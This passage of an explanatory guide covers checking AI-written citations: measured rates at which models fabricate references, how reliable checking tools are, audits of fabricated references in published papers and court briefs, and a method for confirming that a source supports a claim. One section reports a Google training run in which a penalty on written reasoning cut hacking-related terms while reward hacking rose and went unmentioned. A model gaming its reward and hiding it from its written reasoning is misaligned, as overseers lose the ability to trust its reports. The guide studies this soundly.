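Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, again without web search, to supply it. Across the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses named a paper that nobody could find, and only 31.8% were correct in every field checked. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of all, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of its references. The test may be harder than ordinary use, because 50 of the 69 passages were published with a fabricated reference, and some of them may have no suitable paper to name.

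Two reports from November 2026 are much more encouraging. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested models on questions of Thai law. When citing statutes from memory, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one section out of 4,940 and Gemini 4 Argon one out of 3,692, though some small open models invented up to 53%. Statutes are easier to cite correctly than papers, because they have no list of authors and most section numbers within a legal code's range are real. A Russian news report by Gubailovsky, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a broader test by Stanford researchers, who took 50 weaknesses from earlier papers and gave the original prompts to twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models almost never made up references.

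The strongest models may therefore rarely invent sources outright now, at least for the kinds of questions used in these tests. Invention is likely to be more common with smaller or older models, or when the question is about an obscure paper.

Retrieval also shifts the errors from invented works to wrong details. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references from three AI systems of mid-2025. It found that 3% were fabricated and 64% were real works with errors in the entry. ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which searches the web at length, fabricated none and got 78% of its references entirely right.

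If retrieval produces a dead link, the checker can look for it in the Wayback Machine, where an archived copy shows that the page once existed. Rao and colleagues found archived copies for 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent, but for none of those from four OpenAI models with simpler search.

### What a checking tool's warning is worth

Several free programs automate the first three steps. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. A manual check had already found 71 good references and 33 with problems, including wrong authors, faulty DOIs and untraceable works.

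| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the good references. HalRef flagged good references slightly more often than bad ones, so its warnings didn't help identify bad references in this test. This may be partly because it is designed for papers in one conference's format. Badalova and Mayr trace the tools' errors to misread PDFs, gaps in the databases and limits on automated searches, among other causes. They advise checking every flagged reference by hand.

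How often a warning is right also depends on the base rate, the share of references that are bad before anyone runs the tool. If b is the base rate, s the share of bad references the tool catches and f the share of good ones it flags by mistake, then

share of warnings that are right = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

At İlter's rate of 0.14%, about 140 of every 100,000 references would be fabricated. If RefChecker performed as it did in the test, it would flag 136 of them, along with about 50,600 of the 99,860 genuine references. Only about one in 370 of its warnings (0.3%) would point to a fabricated reference. The next table repeats the calculation for 1,000 references at higher rates of fabrication.

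| Where the references come from | Base rate | Fabricated references caught | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI surveys (İlter) | 0.14% | 1 | 506 | 0.3% |
| AI literature searches in physics, mid-2025 | 3% | 29 | 492 | 6% |
| GPT-4o on mental disorders (Linardon and colleagues) | 20% | 194 | 406 | 32% |
| 2026 models without search (Topaz and colleagues) | 35% | 339 | 330 | 51% |

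These numbers are rough because the false-alarm rate comes from 71 references in three documents, and the tool may catch fabricated works more or less often than it catches wrong details. But with any plausible correction, most warnings in the first row would still be wrong. For even half of the warnings to be right at a base rate of 0.14%, a tool could wrongly flag only about one good reference in 700.

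İlter's program came closer, partly because it read the reference lists from the authors' source files instead of from PDFs. It sent 326 references for individual review, and 13 (4%) were fabricated. Writers checking their own manuscripts can get the same advantage by giving a tool the original reference list, if it accepts one.

A tool's developers may report only how many fabrications it catches. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a checker flagged 94 of 100 fabricated references known to have survived peer review at NeurIPS. The test included no genuine references, so a program that flagged everything would have caught all 100. The paper acknowledges this and says the most important next step is to test on a mixture of genuine and fabricated references.

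The tools are more useful for deciding which references to check last. RefChecker raised no warning on 36 of the 104 references, and only one of those had a problem. If a chatbot had fabricated a fifth of a list of 400 references, RefChecker would leave about 160 unflagged, including two or three fabrications. The writer would check the other 240 first, then the unflagged ones as time allowed. A warning is a reason for a person to check a reference, but it doesn't justify deleting the reference or accusing an author.

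Most of these programs also report which field failed to match, so a warning can show the writer what to fix. A wrong year or a missing co-author takes a minute to correct from the work itself. If a flagged reference is fabricated, the writer should check the rest of that list by hand, including the unflagged entries, because 11 of the 13 fabrications İlter reported came from two papers.

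## Measuring how often fabricated citations are published

Many of the references in a draft come from other published papers, so it helps to know how often those papers cite works that don't exist. Several teams measured this in 2026, and their estimates range from one reference in 24,000 to about one in 50. The estimates differ largely because the teams examined different sets of papers and counted different things.

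### The Lancet audit

Maxim Topaz leads a Columbia University team that develops AI for healthcare. He told Fortune (2026) that an AI tool had silently inserted a fabricated source into his work, and he wondered what happens to people who know less about hallucinations than he does. His team's audit appeared as a letter in the medical journal The Lancet on 7 May 2026.

The team collected 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. The papers date from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 and contain 125.6 million references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) and Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) describe the method.

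1. The software kept the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, which is the number of an article's record in the main biomedical index.
2. It retrieved the record for each identifier and scored how closely the record matched the reference.
3. A series of filters removed mismatches with innocent causes, such as abbreviated titles.
4. The software searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If no database had the work, the reference counted as fabricated. If the work existed but the identifier belonged to something else, it counted as an ordinary error.

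The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the number of references as 4,406, apparently with two digits swapped.) In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the weeks of 2026 that the audit covered.

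News reports often add that the rate rose twelvefold. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains that this refers to a separate measure, the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That number rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The share of papers affected rose about tenfold.

The system's precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 references may not be fabricated. The team did not estimate how many fabrications the system missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter gives too little detail about its methods. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because it counts a passing mention the same as a reference that the conclusions depend on.

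About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. At the other extreme, 18 of the 30 references in a paper on urinary surgery were fabricated, and all 18 were attributed to real urologists. The fabrication rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is a problem for outsiders because they often start with reviews.

The audit could not determine what caused the fabrications. Some may come from paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts. For example, the same two people were core authors of 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, and those papers together contained 15 fabricated references.

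### Measuring the excess over a baseline

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measure the share of references that match no known title and how much that share has risen since LLMs came into wide use. They do not decide whether any particular reference is fabricated.

The study covers 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, dated January 2020 to August 2025. The papers come from arXiv, the biology preprint server bioRxiv, SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law, and a 10% sample of PubMed Central. Software looked for each title in two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found no match for 4.9% of them. An LLM then removed entries that did not look like academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. A second attempt at reading the titles cut it to 1.54%. Finally, the team searched Google Scholar and accepted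 a reference if a clear match came up or if several papers cited the same title, so a fabricated title that several papers had cited could pass as real.

Genuine references also fail such searches, because of garbled formatting or gaps in the indexes. The unmatched share stayed fairly steady until late 2022, so the researchers treat that level as their method's ordinary error rate and attribute the rise above it to hallucination. They use a regression, but the idea is simple:

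estimated hallucinated references = number of references × (unmatched share now − unmatched share before LLMs)

Suppose the papers posted on a site in one month contain 100,000 references, and 1.9% of them have no match, up from 1.5% before 2023. The 0.4-point increase gives an estimate of 400 hallucinated references, but the method can't show which of the 1,900 unmatched references those are.

By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues use these trends to estimate that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations across the four collections in 2025. Part of that total is a projection, because the data stop in August and the researchers assume the trends continued to December.

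### Why the two audits disagree

Both teams looked at PubMed Central, so their results are roughly comparable. The Lancet audit checked about 39 references per paper and found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025, or about 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for a few months earlier is about twenty times higher.

Much of the gap probably comes from the Lancet audit's first step, which dropped the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no PubMed record, so a fabricated reference could be counted only if it carried another article's identifier. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report suspects that publishers' or archives' software often attached these identifiers by mistake. The same reader describes a 2025 materials science article with at least nine invented references, one of them by "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". The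 audit could not have found that article, because PubMed doesn't index the journal.

The filters and the four searches also keep genuine references from being counted as fabricated, but they miss some fabrications. The baseline method can overcount, because it includes any rise in unmatched titles, whatever the reason. If authors in 2025 cited more very recent papers that the indexes had not yet added, some of the excess would be genuine references. Zhao and colleagues say that their sensitivity tests gave consistent results, and they consider their figure a lower bound because their method misses fabricated references with real titles. The Lancet count is stronger evidence that a particular paper has a problem, and the excess is probably closer to the total number of fabrications.

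Both teams find that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024. Topaz's team suggests that this timing reflects the 100 to 200 days between submitting and publishing a journal article. That delay can't fully explain the timing, because Zhao and colleagues see the same pattern on preprint servers, where authors don't wait for a journal. Zhao's team suggests that AI search tools and research assistants, which generate citations automatically, may have contributed. Badalova and Mayr point out that neither study shows that an LLM produced any particular citation.

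### Who cites works that don't exist

Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing unmatched references with other papers from the same field and time. Since they couldn't tell which unmatched references were hallucinated, they gave each one a probability of being hallucinated based on its date. If half of a month's unmatched references were in excess of the baseline, each one from that month would get a 50% probability.

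On arXiv and bioRxiv, last authors on papers with hallucinated references had published about 62% fewer papers before 2023 than the comparison group. The gap was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. Solo authors and small teams had higher rates of hallucinated references than large teams. Computer science and the social sciences, where researchers reportedly use LLMs heavily for writing, had higher rates than other fields.

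Zhao and colleagues suggest that less experienced authors know the literature less well and find it harder to spot a false reference. Outsiders have the same difficulty, but the study did not measure theirs. It judged experience by the last author's publication count, so an eminent chemist writing about AI for the first time would count as experienced. Someone else on the team may also have compiled the references.

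The researchers used the wording of arXiv abstracts to estimate how much each subfield relied on LLMs. Across subfields, the correlation between estimated LLM use and the rate of hallucinated references was 0.441. Squaring that gives 0.19, so estimated LLM use accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Individual papers with more signs of AI writing also had higher rates of hallucinated references.

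These correlations can't show that an LLM supplied the false references in a given paper, because a hurried author might use a chatbot to polish the abstract and carelessly copy references from somewhere else. Newer authors may also use LLMs more, check less, or have fewer co-authors to notice a mistake, and the correlations can't separate these effects. The rise in false references in all four collections after 2022 is much stronger evidence that LLMs are a main cause, though it doesn't identify which authors were careless.

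A paper's general appearance is little help in finding fabricated citations. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. Journal prestige is also a weak guide. Biomedical journals in the top tenth by impact had clearly lower rates and those in the bottom tenth had clearly higher ones, but the rate showed no steady trend in between.

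### AI's own conferences

Writers on AI often borrow references from the field's conference papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) audited 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. The researchers used software to extract 741,656 references, keep those that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's venues, and flag 4,104 whose titles had no close match in four databases. They then manually checked the 2,950 papers with flagged references, stopping at the first confirmed hallucination in each.

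Sakai and colleagues confirmed fabricated citations in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences, the share was 3.7%. They call their count a lower bound, and they did not check most references to work from other fields. However, their definition is fairly broad and includes a reference that resembles a real paper but has at least two important details wrong, such as the authors and the page numbers. They also warn that an author may have copied a bad entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

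Nine in ten flagged papers had no confirmed hallucination. Only 5% of papers with a single flagged reference had a confirmed hallucination, compared with 77% of those with four or more. Several warnings from a checking tool are therefore more cause for concern than one.

In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* reports that verified hallucinated references at the main symposium rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when they appeared in 2.3% of papers. It also reports 229 apparent author errors that were in the publisher's database but not in the papers.

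GPTZero, an AI-detection company, produced the best-known figure for NeurIPS. It scanned 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025 and listed 100 hallucinated citations in 53 of them (1.1%). GPTZero has a commercial interest in the result. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, notes that the company raised $10 million from investors in 2024 and that ICLR, another large AI conference, hired it to check submissions for fabricated citations. GPTZero says that its tool is more than 99% accurate and that a staff member verified every flagged citation. It also published each citation with a note on what was wrong, so others can check the list themselves.

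The NeurIPS board replied that such errors do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author may have given an LLM a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference. Many authors would not notice if the result was wrong. In a survey of 97 researchers that Tay cites, 41.5% said they paste formatted references without checking them.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts GPTZero's 100 citations by type. Sixty-six were wholly invented, 27 mixed real and false details, and 4 carried the identifier of an unrelated paper. One listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others" and still passed review. Ansari did the sorting alone, largely from GPTZero's notes. The paper also reports that every citation combined more than one kind of failure, but the procedure guaranteed this result by giving each citation both a primary and a secondary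 category.

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used RefChecker, a tool they built, and found at least two likely hallucinated references in roughly 1 in 20 papers at NeurIPS 2025 and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference. They counted only references to works that do not exist and references with substantial mismatches in author lists. GPTZero found a much lower rate, with at least one hallucinated reference in about 1 in 90 NeurIPS papers.

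False alarms could explain part of the difference. If a tool wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 200, and each paper had 60 references, nearly 4% of papers would have two or more false flags by chance. RefChecker's false-alarm rate was far higher than that in Badalova and Mayr's small test, but that test counted every kind of warning, while Russinovich and colleagues used a stricter definition and ran a second web search on unresolved references. GPTZero may also have missed many fabricated references. Hand-checking a random sample of papers from the same conference would show which count is more accurate.

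### How 17% became 0.14%

İlter's rate of 0.14% for surveys of LLM research replaced a much higher one. Version 1 of the audit, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 surveys led to no identifiable work. It called this an "equilibrium of decay" and projected how errors would accumulate as later surveys copied from earlier ones.

A reader, Rafał Wrona, then asked how the 17% fitted with the paper's own breakdown of the failures, which classed 78.5% of them as parsing failures, in which the software had misread the text. Asking this required no knowledge of AI. İlter rechecked the data and in November 2026 published version 2, which explains four errors.

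1. The search pattern for DOIs captured too much. Extracting text from a PDF can delete the space after a DOI, and the pattern then took in the following words as well. One genuine DOI went to the lookup service with "URLhttps://doi.org/" attached, failed, and entered the count as a hallucinated identifier. Of 154 supposedly broken links, 116 had extra text of this kind and 33 were cut short.
2. The software extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Those papers contain 3,079 references, a third of the total.
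3. The archived data do not reproduce the statistics for individual papers. The highest rate, 58.8%, came from before a step that reclassified some citations, while the overall 17.0% came from after it.
4. Version 1 gave the study period as 16 months, but the surveys span only four and a half. That is too short to support a claim that the rate was stable.

Lost spaces also prevented genuine titles from matching, and the software seems to have treated pieces of tables and captions as references. İlter traced all 939 citations that version 1 had flagged as phantoms. Of these, 652 were correct references, and 208 matched no entry in any of the reference lists. The remaining 79 included real works with faulty details and items such as web pages, but no fabrications. Version 1 had missed all 13 of the fabrications that İlter later found, nine of which were in papers from which version 1 had extracted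 nothing.

Version 2, which avoids PDFs, found its 13 fabrications among 9,012 checkable references to scholarly works, a rate of 0.14% with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25%. The true uncertainty is wider because that calculation treats references as independent, while most of the fabrications came from two papers. A different sample of 50 surveys might include no such papers or several. Claude helped prepare the verdicts on the references that İlter reviewed individually, and no second person checked them independently.

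A citation of the 17% figure made in early 2026 still passes every check that the paper exists, although the current version of the paper withdraws the claim.

### Where the 110,000 comes from

Another common figure is that more than 110,000 papers from 2025 contain fabricated citations. It comes from an analysis that the journal Nature published in April 2026. According to the news site The Slop, Nature and the company Grounded AI examined more than 4,000 publications from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. They confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65 of them, or about 1.6%. Applying that share to the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 gives a little over 110,000.

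The figure of 110,000 papers is an extrapolation from the 4,000, not a count. Even if the 4,000 were a random sample, sampling error alone would give a range of about 86,000 to 141,000. The calculation also assumes that thousands of other publishers have the same rate as these five. Grounded AI, like GPTZero, has a product to sell. *The fake citation landscape*, by Morley, the company's head of product, demonstrates its citation-checking platform on examples of fabricated citations.

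The figure counts papers, so it is not a competing estimate to the 146,932 from Zhao and colleagues, which counts citations in four collections. A writer citing the Nature analysis can rely more on its count of 65 papers out of about 4,000 than on its extrapolation.

### Published rates and rates on request

The table summarizes the results. The share of papers affected is always higher than the share of references, because each paper contains dozens of references and counts as affected if even one is fabricated.

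| Audit | Papers examined | Share of references | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet audit | Biomedical, late 2025 and early 2026 | About 0.013% | 0.36% |
| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, August 2025 | 0.27% | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | arXiv, August 2025 | 0.39% | – |
| İlter | 50 AI surveys, 2025–26 | 0.14% | 8% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-processing conferences, 2025 | – | 2.59% |
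| GPTZero | NeurIPS 2025 | – | 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | Usually below 1% | About 5%, with two or more |
| Nature and Grounded AI | Five publishers, 2025 | – | 1.6% |

All of these are far below the rates in experiments that ask a model for references. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 with rates of 19.9% to 91.4%, and regard such figures as an upper bound because no person checks the output. The two kinds of rate are connected roughly like this:

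published rate = share of references taken from a model × model's fabrication rate × share of fabrications that survive checking

If authors take 5% of their references from a chatbot, 20% of those are fabricated, and 30% of the fabrications get published, then about 0.3% of published references are fabricated. The rate is the same if authors take 30% of their references from a chatbot, 5% of those are fabricated, and 20% of the fabrications get published. A low rate of fabricated citations in published papers therefore doesn't show that the chatbot is reliable.

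Researchers already know many of the works they cite, which lowers the first number. The second is often higher in experiments than in ordinary use, because many tests turn off web search or choose obscure subjects. For the third, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations get past arXiv's moderators, so authors probably do most of whatever removal happens.

The rate of fabricated citations in an outsider's draft can be much closer to the rates found in experiments than to those found in published papers. Suppose a writer takes 80% of a 400-item reference list from a chatbot and, not knowing the field well, catches only a tenth of the fabrications. About 58 false references would remain if the model fabricates 20% of its references, and about three if it is a newer model that fabricates only 1%.

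## Checking that a source supports the claim

A draft can cite only real sources and still make many claims that those sources don't support. These errors are harder to find than fabricated references because the reference itself is correct. The title and authors match, the link works, and the page is usually about the right subject. In the reports that Onweller and colleagues collected from GPT-5.4, all the links worked and 93.7% led to a relevant page, but only 47.7% of the cited facts agreed with the source.

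A catalogue can show in seconds whether a paper exists, but it doesn't list every claim the paper supports, so a person has to read it. One sentence may be enough to confirm a claim, though the reader may have to go through the whole document before concluding that it doesn't support the claim. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes misstatements of what real cases decided as "trickier" errors in court filings than fake cases and fake quotations.

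### Writing the passage beside the claim

The basic method is to copy the supporting passage next to the claim and compare the two. Researchers who grade AI-written reports have written instructions for this, many of which work just as well for a writer checking a draft. The steps below draw on two sets of these instructions. One is from *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports. The other is from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces errors in such reports to the part of the system that made them.

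1. Decide which claims the citation covers. A sentence can make several claims, and a citation at the end of a paragraph may belong to the last sentence or to all of them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* tells its human annotators to look at the surrounding text as well as the citation marker.

2. Find the passage. The checker searches the source for the claim's numbers and key terms, then for paraphrases of those terms, because whoever wrote the claim may have reworded the original. If the passage turns up in an abstract or press release, it is worth finding the same result in the body of the paper, which is more likely to give the conditions.

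3. Copy the passage beside the claim, word for word, with its page number and the sentences around it. If there is nothing to copy, the space stays empty.

4. Compare the subject, quantity, conditions and strength. The subject is what the researchers measured. The quantity includes the unit, what the percentage is a percentage of, and whether a change is relative or in percentage points. The conditions include which systems the researchers tested, on what and when. Strength covers the difference between "may" and "does", or between two things happening together and one causing the other.

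5. Record whether the claim is supported, partly supported, contradicted, or without a supporting passage. Under the rules in *CompareDR*, a source that supports only one part of a claim gives partial support, and the judge may not fill in missing premises.

*CompareDR* also calls for separate verdicts on the citation and the fact, and doesn't accept a citation just because another source supports the claim. If the claim is true but the cited paper doesn't show it, the writer still has to replace the citation.

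In the invented paper, Halvorsen and Okoye reported that three models failed a set of block-stacking puzzles. The claim "Language models cannot plan ahead" changes the subject from puzzles to planning in general, leaves out that the result covers only three models, and strengthens "failed" to "cannot". When a source supports only part of a claim, the easiest repair is usually to narrow the claim until it matches the passage.

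### Google's 61%

In October 2026 Google published its safety findings on a new model, Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduced the company's approach, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. One finding concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task properly. In one training run, a penalty for such shortcuts had also affected the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. A writer on AI risk might summarise the result like this:

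> A penalty on the model's written reasoning cut cheating by 61% (Google, 2026).

The source and the number are both real. Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage, from section 3.4.5.2 of the report, in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The table compares that passage with the draft sentence.

| | Draft sentence | Google's passage |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Cheating | How often hacking-related terms appeared |
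| Quantity | Fell by 61% | The terms fell by a relative 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by a relative 26% |
| Conditions | None given | One small training run, not part of any production model |
| Strength | The penalty reduced cheating | A comparison run gives evidence that the penalty reduced the mentions |

The draft sentence gets the direction wrong. Signs of cheating went up, and the model wrote about cheating less. The share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

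A more careful version, "openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%", is also wrong. At the start of training, the model mentioned about 89 of every 100 hacks. If the 26% rise in signs of hacking means 26% more hacks, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the model mentioned 63.6% of them, or about 80. Openly discussed hacks would then have fallen by about 10%. This is a rough estimate, because signs of hacking are not a count of hacks, but it shows that a fall in hacking-related terms is different from a fall in openly discussed shortcuts.

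An accurate sentence would be longer: "In one small training run at Google, a penalty that reached the model's written reasoning reduced hacking-related terms by 61%, while signs of hacking rose by 26%." A non-expert could write this after looking up "reward hacking". Google's report gives both figures in one sentence, so anyone who copied that whole sentence beside the claim would have seen the problem.

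### A corrected brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*

In January 2026 the plaintiffs in *Leiske v. Kidd* filed a brief in Delaware's Court of Chancery that their lawyer had revised with a generative AI tool. Five days later the other side told the court that the brief contained invented citations, quotations and statements of law. The lawyer filed a corrected version the next day.

In the 1 July opinion in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the judge found that the writer of a corrected brief had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis". Her example is *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real decision from 2002. The brief still cited it for the principle that Delaware courts recognise that fiduciaries, such as company directors, almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve. *Perconti* is about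 using corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that principle.

Removing the quotation marks made the error harder to find. In an earlier case, *An v. Archblock* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2025), Vice Chancellor Will searched the legal database Westlaw for the exact words of one of the suspicious quotations in a motion and found only the motion itself. That search can expose a false quotation but not a false paraphrase, because even an accurate paraphrase might not match the source's wording.

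The day after filing the corrected brief, the lawyer wrote to the court that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". *Perconti* was real but did not support his argument. He would have discovered this if he had tried to copy a supporting passage from the decision, because it contained none. Will ordered him to explain why he had kept the flawed statements of law and whether he had personally reviewed the decisions when he made the correction.

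The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). He had a junior lawyer and a paralegal check the citations and didn't recheck them himself. The court later ordered him to pay $2,500. His clients still won the fee dispute, so a good case can contain citations that don't support it.

Writers who can't find a quotation in its source may be tempted to turn it into a paraphrase. In *The Future of Truth*, the false quotations attributed to Lisa Feldman Barrett were also wrong about emotions. Paraphrasing them would have removed the false wording but still attributed claims to her that she didn't make.

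### How often sources fail to support claims

Published rates of citation support depend heavily on what each study counts. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) gives a citation 1 point for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. Suppose 60 of a report's 100 citations fully support their claims, 30 partly support them and 10 don't support them. The average score is 0.5, while the support rate is 60% if only full support counts and 90% if partial support also counts.

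Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models a set of 130 research questions and had an LLM compare each cited sentence with its source. Under their strict standard, a sentence scored zero if the source contradicted it, didn't contain the fact or left the matter uncertain. Scores ranged from 24% for OSS-120B, an open model, to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The method may have lowered these scores, because when a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover.

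GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both cited sources less accurately when they searched more. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of cited facts that agreed with their sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a long report with many citations can look well researched even when the sources don't support most of its cited facts.

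Revision can also damage sound citations. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tested research agents revising their own reports. OpenAI's agent lost an average of 7 supported claims and about 11 citations. When another agent, Sonar, revised after reflecting on its own draft, 68% of the new reports contained no citations. The support check, like the comparison of quotations, therefore has to come after the last AI edit.

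For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, a serious sourcing problem in 31% and a major accuracy problem in 20%. The 31% is not comparable with the rates for research reports, because it counts answers rather than individual citations and includes answers with missing sources as well as misleading ones. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because the assistants compete with them for audiences.

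Legal research tools retrieve real cases and statutes from their publishers' own collections, but they can still cite sources that don't support their claims. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions registered in advance. The tools gave hallucinated answers 17% to 33% of the time. As infoDOCKET's *AI on Trial* (2024) explains, this range includes both incorrect answers and "misgrounded" ones, which describe the law correctly but cite a source that doesn't support the description. The rate of unsupported citations alone could therefore be lower. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the results because the study seems to have tested older versions of the products.

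Human authors also cite sources that don't support their claims. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had compared about 32,000 statements in medical articles with the sources they cited. ("Quotation" here means any statement credited to a source, with or without quotation marks.) On average, 16.9% of the statements were inaccurate, and about half of those errors were serious. Accuracy had not clearly improved over time.

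By comparison, between 23% and 61% of the cited facts from the leading models failed Onweller and colleagues' test. Some of that gap may come from the test's stricter standard and automated judge, and from the difference in subjects. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that those models cited less faithfully than medical researchers do. Even at the human rate, about one in six statements that a writer copies from a medical paper's account of other research will be wrong in some way, so the writer should check the original study as well. No comparable figure exists for papers about AI.

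### Software that checks support

An LLM can compare a claim with its source much faster than a person can, and Onweller and colleagues used one to judge the reports in their study. They adjusted it after reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand, which is a small sample for estimating how often it errs. They also cite AttributionBench, a 2024 benchmark that tests how well models can classify whether a source supports a statement. Even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored only 80% on a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported statements. Current models are probably better, but they have a known bias towards their own output when judging text. A writer who drafts with one company's model should therefore check the draft with another company's.

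Even a fairly accurate tool misses many errors when a draft has many. Suppose a tool correctly judges 80% of supported claims and 80% of unsupported ones, and a draft has 400 cited claims.

| Share of claims unsupported | Claims flagged | Flags that are right | Claims passed | Passed but unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17%, near the human rate in medicine | 120 | 54 (45%) | 280 | 14 (5%) |
| 50%, near GPT-5.4's rate | 200 | 160 (80%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |

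In an AI-written draft with many unsupported claims, the tool's flags are much more reliable than a reference checker's warnings about published papers, but its approvals are less reliable. In the second row, one in five of the claims the tool approved would still be unsupported.

It is safer to use the tool to find passages and have a person judge whether they support the claim. The writer asks the tool to copy the exact words that support each claim, searches the source for those words, and then makes the four comparisons. The search exposes an invented passage immediately. Some systems, such as Anthropic's Citations feature, make the search easier by giving the position of the cited text in the document. But a real passage can still fail to support the claim, and the tool may leave out a qualification from the next paragraph. If the tool finds no passage, the writer still has to check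 the source, because the tool may have missed one.

A list of possible errors can also help the person doing the comparison. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) sorts the mistakes in AI answers about scientific papers into 20 patterns. The researchers watched ten scientists evaluate answers about their own papers, and the list seemed to help them notice subtle hallucinations and citation errors they had overlooked. The study was small, and an outsider knows far less about a paper than its author does. While the list was being developed, an expert noticed that an answer about a microphone array had mixed up the order of the array's tests, which a model developer had missed. An outsider could catch that mistake only if the passage copied from the paper included the order.

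## Checking technical and dated claims without expertise in AI

A claim can match its source exactly and still be wrong. The source may be out of date, or its method may not support its conclusions. A non-expert working alone can't fully rule out either problem, and asking a chatbot for a second opinion is risky because people often fail to notice when it misleads them.

### Whether beginners notice

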